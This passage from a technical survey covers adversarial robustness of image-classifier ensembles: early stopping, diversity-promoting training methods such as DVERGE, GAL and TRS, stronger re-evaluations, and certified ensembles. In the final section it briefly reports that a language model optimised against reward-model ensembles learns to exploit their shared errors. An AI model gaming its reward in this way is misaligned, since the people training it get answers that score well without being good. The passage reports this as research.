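| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |

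The best epoch came later as the amount of data grew, and with 500,000 images or more, stopping early had no benefit. In a second set of runs, with larger batches, the best epoch without generated data was 86 of 400. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen from 54.6% to 44.9% and clean accuracy from 84.4% to 82.2%. With 20 million generated images, the best epoch was 370, and clean accuracy then rose only from 91.3% to 91.5%.

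Stopping early therefore didn't reduce clean accuracy in the runs without generated data, though it did in most of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Wang and colleagues' use of TRADES doesn't seem to explain it, because clean accuracy still rose late in training when Rice and colleagues used TRADES with the same kind of budget.

With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Five repeated runs in a similar setup had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the difference. Stopping such a network a few hundred epochs into a long run would make it weaker, and an ensemble would need much more diversity to compensate.

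With very little data, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes an experiment with 20 training pictures of birds and an attack that changed the lighting. With early stopping, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to the attack but also caused more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and with so few examples the second effect was larger.

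### Separating stronger members from greater diversity

Robust overfitting gives early-stopped ensembles an advantage unrelated to diversity. If stopping early raises every member's robust accuracy by 8 points, the ensemble will probably improve even if its members are just as similar. The members' gain may easily be larger than the gain from diversity, since Grefenstette and colleagues gained only 3 points by averaging two separately trained robust networks.

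To separate the two effects, researchers need four measurements under the same attack and budget. The figures in this example are invented:

| Stopping point | Single network | Ensemble | Benefit of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Late | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

The early ensemble beats the late one by 13 points. Of these, 8 come from stronger members, since a single early network scores 12% and a single late one scores 4%. The other 5 come from a larger gain from ensembling, which adds 8 points for the early networks and 3 for the late ones. Comparing only the two ensembles would not separate these effects.

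Even the 5 points may not be due to diversity. Combining networks multiplied robust accuracy by 1.67 at the early stopping point and by 1.75 at the late one, so the late ensemble's relative gain was slightly larger. Stronger members can also make a vote or an average more effective even if they are just as alike. One way to check is to attack the late networks with a smaller budget, chosen so that a single late network also scores 12%. If the late ensemble then also reaches 20%, the early ensemble's larger gain came from its members' strength. If it reaches only 15%, greater diversity among the early networks is a more likely explanation, and attacks should also transfer between them less often.

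The extra ensemble benefit is hard to measure precisely because it combines four uncertain numbers. If each number came from a separate sample of 1,000 test images, the estimate of 5 points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, not counting variation between seeds. Using the same images for all four numbers and taking the early and late networks from the same training runs should reduce the error.

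### The nearest experiment

Zimmer and Karame come closest to this comparison, but they varied the step size rather than the stopping epoch. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with early stopping, and compared single networks with ensembles that differed only in their initialisation. They tested a transfer attack, which used ten surrogate models with several architectures, and a query attack, in which the attacker sent altered images to the target up to 500 times and used the target's output scores to improve them. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the result for a single network, then for an ensemble of seven.

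| Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% / 87% | 48% / 52% | 13% / 28% |
| 0.001 | 89% / 92% | 31% / 28% | 20% / 35% |
| 0.01 | 93% / 95% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 35% |
| 0.1 | 95% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 26% / 40% |

Between the largest and smallest step sizes, the ensemble gained 52 points against the transfer attack and a single network gained 48, so the benefit of combining networks grew by only 4 points. Against the query attack, both the single network and the ensemble did worse at the smallest step size. The benefit of combining seven networks was nearly the same at both step sizes (15 and 14 points), so almost all of the change was in the individual networks.

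A very small step size resembles early stopping in that the weights may travel less far in the same number of epochs, but it can also lead to a different kind of solution. Zimmer and Karame argue that small steps produce less smooth networks, whose gradients differ more from those of typical surrogates. All ten surrogates used the default settings, including a step size of 0.1. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead train surrogates with small steps, which might be much more effective.

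As in the study by Andreina and colleagues, the robust scores include wrong answers that the attack leaves unchanged. The single network has 83% clean accuracy, so up to 17 points of its 48% robust score could be such answers.

Zimmer and Karame also searched for combinations of step size, weight decay, momentum and batch size that resisted both attacks. The best seven-member ensemble had 90% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy of 47% against transfer attacks and 46% against query attacks. Their recommended settings needed 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the defaults. The other settings changed at the same time, so the effect of the shorter training is unknown.

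### Choosing a stopping point

The best epoch varies so much with the data and training method that a fixed rule, such as stopping halfway, would be unreliable. Researchers can choose the epoch by measurement:

1. Before training starts, set aside validation images that no member will train on, and decide how much clean accuracy to give up at most.
2. Save every member's weights at the same epochs, more often around drops in the step size, where robustness can change quickly.
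3. At each saved epoch, attack the whole ensemble through its combined output. Record its clean and robust accuracy, together with those of each member under an attack on that member alone.
4. Build adversarial examples on each member and test them on the others. Count only images that both members classify correctly before the attack.
5. Choose the epoch with the highest robust accuracy for the whole ensemble on the validation images, within the limit on clean accuracy.
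6. Run the strongest available attacks on the chosen ensemble, using test images that played no part in the choice, and report that result.

Transfer rates help explain the result but shouldn't determine when to stop training, because two barely trained networks may rarely share adversarial examples and still both be easy to attack. The ensemble's best epoch may also differ from its members' best epochs.

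A faster attack can narrow down the candidate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints with 40 steps of PGD and used the slower AutoAttack only for the final evaluation. The faster attack must still be strong enough not to favour a checkpoint that seems robust only because gradient masking hides adversarial examples. The final transfer tests should include undertrained surrogates, since the attacker can stop training at a different epoch from the defender.

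Reporting the highest score among many checkpoints overstates accuracy, just as reporting the best of several seeds does. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about what 1,000 images would give at 50% accuracy, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail on the same images, so the real bias is usually smaller. Rice and colleagues used only 1,000 validation images to choose a checkpoint with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint.

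## Other ways to make members differ

Training methods that directly make members differ can reduce the transfer of attacks between them far more than different seeds do. On CIFAR-10, one such method cut the share of attacks that transferred between members to between 3% and 6%. But in 2022 a stronger attack removed much, and in some cases nearly all, of the robustness these methods had seemed to provide. Another difficulty is that some changes that make each member more robust also make the members more alike.

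### Pushing apart outputs and gradients

The members of a seed ensemble train separately. Most diversity methods instead train the members together and add a loss term that depends on several of them at once.

The earliest of the four best-known methods, ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), works on the members' outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the members to agree on the right answer but to disagree about which wrong answer comes next. ADP removes the correct class from each member's prediction and scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix V, the loss for one training image is

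Σ Lₖ − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(V′V)

where Lₖ is the ordinary loss of member k, H(p̄) is the entropy of the mean prediction, and α and β set the strength of the two added terms. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide.

For two members, the determinant is 1 − cos². Suppose one member, shown a picture of a cat, gives "dog" a probability of 0.08 and "frog" 0.02, while the other gives them 0.02 and 0.08. The cosine is 0.47 and the determinant is 0.78. Because probabilities can't be negative, the determinant reaches 1 only if the members put the probability they don't give to "cat" on entirely different classes. Ideally, an attack that pushes one member from "cat" towards "dog" would then push the other towards a different class.

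Pang and colleagues proved that the method has no effect without the entropy term. The determinant depends only on the angles between the vectors, so the members could lower their ordinary losses to zero by putting all their probability on the correct class. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, so the method can make the members differ there. A more serious limitation is that ADP shapes the answers to training images but doesn't control how those answers change when an attacker alters the input.

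GAL (gradient alignment loss), which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2019, acts on the members' input gradients. It adds

λ · log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of members and g is a member's loss gradient with respect to the input. The exponential concentrates training on the most similar pair. With three members and pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0, the first pair gets 55% of the weight and each of the others 22%.

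GAL can also make an ensemble look safer than it is. If the loss gradients of three members have equal length and pairwise cosines of −0.5, they add up to zero. The mean loss then has no gradient at that point for an attack to follow, even though each member is as easy to fool as before.

*TRS* addresses two weaknesses of this approach. It penalises the absolute value of the cosine, so gradients that point in opposite directions are penalised as much as gradients that point in the same direction, and the penalty is lowest when they are at right angles. It also penalises large gradients anywhere in a small region around each training image. This second penalty comes from the bound on transfer, in which dissimilar gradients guarantee little unless the networks are also smooth.

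### One step of DVERGE

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, acts on the non-robust features that each member has learned. It starts from an ordinary seed ensemble that has already been trained. At the beginning of each epoch, the program picks one layer of the network at random. It then processes each batch as follows:

1. It draws a batch of target images x and a separate batch of source images xₛ with labels yₛ. Suppose that one target shows a dog and the source paired with it shows a ship.
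2. For each member j, it searches for an altered ship that produces nearly the same values in the chosen layer as the dog does. In symbols, it minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖² over all images z within a max-norm distance ε of the ship. The search takes ten PGD steps.
3. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member j processes it much like a dog. The small alteration therefore contains features that member j associates with dogs.
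4. Every other member i computes its loss on this image with the label "ship". Its total loss is Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ), summed over the distilled images x′ⱼ of all the other members.
5. Each member takes one gradient step to lower its own total.

Yang and colleagues first considered maximising the members' loss on the distilled images under the label "dog". This loss measures how little the members' weaknesses overlap, but it has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They instead trained the members to classify the images as "ship", which has a similar effect and a well-defined optimum. They also dropped the loss on unaltered images, because the distilled images are close enough to the originals to serve the same purpose.

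In adversarial training, a network learns to resist attacks on itself, so it has to give up its fragile features. A DVERGE member trains only on images built to fool the other members. It can keep fragile features as long as they aren't the ones that fool the others, which explains why DVERGE lowers clean accuracy much less than adversarial training does.

### What DVERGE gained

The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with the clean accuracy of the plain seed ensembles for comparison. The transfer attack has a budget of 0.03 and the white-box attack 0.01, so the last two columns aren't comparable with each other.

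| Members | Clean accuracy, seeds only | Clean accuracy, DVERGE | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 91.4% | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 91.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| 8 | 94.4% | 91.1% | 63.6% | 57.9% |

Under the same attacks, the seed ensembles kept 0% and at most 3%. DVERGE was therefore much more robust, though its clean accuracy was 2.4 to 3.3 points lower, and unlike the seed ensembles it improved steadily as members were added. Its other main drawback is computation, since training three members took 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for the seed ensemble and 11.5 for adversarial training.

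The protection is weaker than it appears from the transfer column, because the surrogates were ordinary seed ensembles and an attacker who knows about the defence can train surrogates with DVERGE as well. With those surrogates, accuracy at a budget of 0.03 fell to 23.8%, 26.7% and 32.0%. Under a white-box attack with the same budget, accuracy was 2.2%, 5.2% and 10.7%, averaged over three runs.

The improvement comes from attacks on one member fooling the others less often. In three-member ensembles, 3% to 6% of the successful attacks on one DVERGE member also fooled another. For ADP the share was 60% to 70%, and for GAL it was more than 80% between two of the three members. But DVERGE doesn't reliably keep the share low for every pair. In one five-member ensemble with a larger distillation budget, 79% of the attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth.

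DVERGE is also relevant to the claim about training length. Yang and colleagues remark that transfer between members falls very early in training, and they suggest shortening the later epochs to save time. "Early" here refers to the second phase of training, which begins after the members have completed 200 ordinary epochs, so the remark doesn't support stopping a seed ensemble early. Transfer fell during this second phase and stayed low. Long training therefore doesn't force networks to share weaknesses if the loss discourages it, and when fully trained networks do share weaknesses, further training can still make them differ.

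### The re-evaluation of 2022

Two years later, *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu) tested the same four methods with an attack designed for ensembles. It argued that ordinary attacks make these defences look more robust than they are, because the softmax in each member can hide that member's gradients, and because gradients trained to differ can cancel out when the attacker adds them, as in the three-gradient example.

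The table compares accuracy in earlier evaluations with accuracy under the new attack. All figures are for averaged probabilities on CIFAR-10 and a white-box budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. Each cell gives results for three, five and eight members.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Earlier robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93% / 93% / 93% | 29% / 25% / 20% | 0.3% / 0.7% / 1.3% |
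| GAL | 89% / 91% / 92% | 19% / 41% / 56% | 0.5% / 16% / 27% |
| TRS | 70% / 69% / 73% | 20% / 23% / 24% | 8% / 12% / 16% |
| DVERGE | 92% / 92% / 92% | 47% / 56% / 60% | 25% / 40% / 56% |

ADP does no better than a plain seed ensemble, which kept 1% to 3% accuracy under a weaker attack with the same budget. DVERGE with eight members lost only four points, so it does have an advantage at this budget, but the advantage disappears quickly as the budget grows. Yu and colleagues report that most of the ensemble defences had robust accuracy at or near 0% at budgets within 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and within 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The TRS ensembles were retrained from published code because no trained models were available, so their low clean accuracy may be partly due to the retraining.

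The re-evaluation also weakens the third link in the claim about training length, the step from shared weaknesses to the defeat of the whole ensemble. Attacks on averaged ensembles of eight could succeed while fooling only three members, if those three were confident enough to outweigh the rest. An ensemble can therefore fail without its members sharing a weakness. Low transfer between members is good evidence that one member's adversarial examples won't fool another, but weaker evidence that the averaged ensemble will resist attack.

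Voting avoids that problem, but it was usually the least robust way to combine the members. Eight DVERGE members kept 46% with a vote, 56% with averaged probabilities and 60% with averaged logits. This may be partly because a vote counts a barely correct member and a very confident one equally.

### Later methods

*To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that returns to training members separately, each on its own altered version of the training data. The members can therefore train in parallel, like those of a seed ensemble.

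The method first divides the possible weaknesses among the members. With ten classes there are 90 directions of attack, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "ship" to "frog". In an ensemble of three, each direction may remain a weakness of only one member, so each member keeps 30 weaknesses and learns to resist the other 60. To prepare the data, the method splits each image into frequencies, keeps the strong ones and replaces weak ones with those of an adversarial perturbation towards a chosen class. The image keeps its true label. An attack from "cat" to "dog" should then fool only one of the three members.

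The three-member ensemble had 90.2% clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 51.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 19.4% at 0.02, compared with 43.3% and 13.7% for DVERGE. With 20 members, accuracy at 0.02 rose to 28.9%.

These scores are probably too high. Robustness should be judged by the strongest attack, and simpler attacks in the same experiment were more effective than AutoAttack, leaving 48.5% and 16.6%. The main experiments also didn't include the MORA attack, under which a three-member DVERGE ensemble kept about 25% at a budget of 0.01, far less than the 43.3% here. The new method may still be better than DVERGE, but by how much is uncertain.

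Certified ensembles avoid this problem because their guarantee holds against every attack within the budget. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class appears with probability at least p, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

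can alter the answer. Here R is a Euclidean length and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a class that wins 84% of the time is safe up to a radius of about 1. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

The five members differ in how much noise they see in training and in how strongly their training labels are softened. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, this ensemble had a certified accuracy of 20%, compared with 16% for an earlier ensemble method and 11% for a single network. A version that combined answers in the same way but trained all its members with the same noise level reached 15%, so varying the noise seems to help at this radius.

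A radius of 1.0 covers every attack that changes each of the 3,072 values by at most 1/√3072, or 0.018. That is almost the budget at which Yu and colleagues found most uncertified ensemble defences close to 0%. However, this protection comes with a large loss of accuracy, as the certified ensemble classified only 47% of images correctly at radius zero. Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded less often than against the earlier ensemble, but they built those attacks on one member at a time, so the result is weak evidence about an attack on all five.

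### Strong members or different members

Lowering a single network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input, can make the network more robust. If the correct class leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of input distance, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Halving the constant doubles this distance if the lead stays the same.

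*LOTOS* (2024), a paper on training robust ensembles, reports that lowering the members' Lipschitz constant makes each one harder to attack but also makes attacks transfer more easily between them. The linear model with leftover initial weights had the same trade-off, since shrinking those weights made each member harder to attack but made the members' gradients more alike. To limit transfer while keeping the Lipschitz constant low, LOTOS makes corresponding layers of different members most sensitive in different directions.

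DVERGE's experiments show a similar conflict between reducing the transfer of attacks among members and making each member robust. Attacks transferred less between members when Yang and colleagues distilled features from the last layers, but each member was more robust on its own when they used early layers. The early layers gave the more robust ensemble, with 51% accuracy under the transfer attack at a budget of 0.03, compared with 33% to 37% for the last layers.

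Adversarial training may make networks' weaknesses more alike, even across architectures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four ordinary and four adversarially trained image classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. For each network and image, they recorded whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss, lower it or hardly affect it, then computed the cosine similarity between different networks' maps of these effects. The similarity was near zero for pairs of ordinary networks and for mixed pairs, but consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained networks.

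Attacks followed the same pattern, though few of them transferred. With a budget of 4/255, PGD attacks built on one adversarially trained network fooled a second one 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred attacks succeeded about 18% as often as direct ones. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 always fooled that network but fooled the other three ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time.

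This seems to conflict with Crawford and colleagues' finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks are more often specific to one seed. But Crawford and colleagues used a single architecture and budgets large enough to defeat ordinary networks easily, while Wang and colleagues used different architectures and a small budget. Neither study shows that a seed ensemble of adversarially trained members would be worse than one of ordinary members, since a 5.8% transfer rate is still low. The newer results suggest that changing the architecture may add less diversity among robust networks than expected.

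### Training the ensemble as one model

The conflict is less severe if the members are trained together to resist attacks. Grefenstette and colleagues found that a jointly trained pair of networks was five points more robust than a separately trained pair. A single wider network with about as many weights as a pair did no better than the separately trained pair, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

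Joint training attacks the averaged prediction and then updates all members to lower the loss of that average. For one image, the update of member m is its ordinary gradient multiplied by

pₘ / Σ pₖ

where p is the probability that a member gives to the correct class. If two members give it 0.9 and 0.1, the first receives 90% of the training signal and the second 10%. Members that are already good at an image therefore learn most from it, which encourages them to specialise.

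The four-member ensemble shows strong signs of such specialisation:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

Most of these members are poor classifiers on their own, but under attack the ensemble beats its best member by almost six points. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust and so has more influence there, but they didn't test this. A researcher who judged the members one at a time would have rejected a good ensemble.

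Adding a separate diversity term to adversarial training has had less success. Yang and colleagues combined adversarial training with DVERGE in ensembles of eight. This raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% but lowered white-box accuracy at a budget of 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. In the combined loss, the diversity term grows with the number of members and starts to outweigh the adversarial term. Yu and colleagues found that robust accuracy in such ensembles fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight.

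### When members share their pretraining

Developers now often train a large network on general data (pretraining) and then train it further on a specific task (fine-tuning). In most ensembles of such networks, the members start fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, which sets the order of the examples and the initial weights of any new layers.

Starting all members from the same pretrained network should leave less room for diversity. In the least-squares case, two runs that start from the same weights never separate. In deep networks, a different data order does separate them, but Kwok and colleagues found that disturbances have much less effect once training is under way, and a pretrained network is well past that stage.

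*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in ensembles of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. A language model trained to maximise such a score acts somewhat like an attacker, because it can find answers that score well without being good. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds were more robust to this than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than a single reward model. But even with separate pretraining, all members shared some errors, which the language model learned to exploit. This "attack" changes whole answers and has no perturbation budget, so the result may not apply to images.

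Some later evidence from image encoders suggests that shared pretraining isn't enough by itself to make attacks transfer. Wang and colleagues tested three encoders made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. Attacks transferred between the three, but attacks built on the original CLIP transferred only weakly to them. This doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the three encoders used different fine-tuning methods and were harder to fool than the original. A direct test would compare fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network with fine-tuned copies of several, using the same fine-tuning method and attack. If separate pretraining is necessary, a seed ensemble loses its main attraction, since pretraining usually takes by far the most compute of any part of training.
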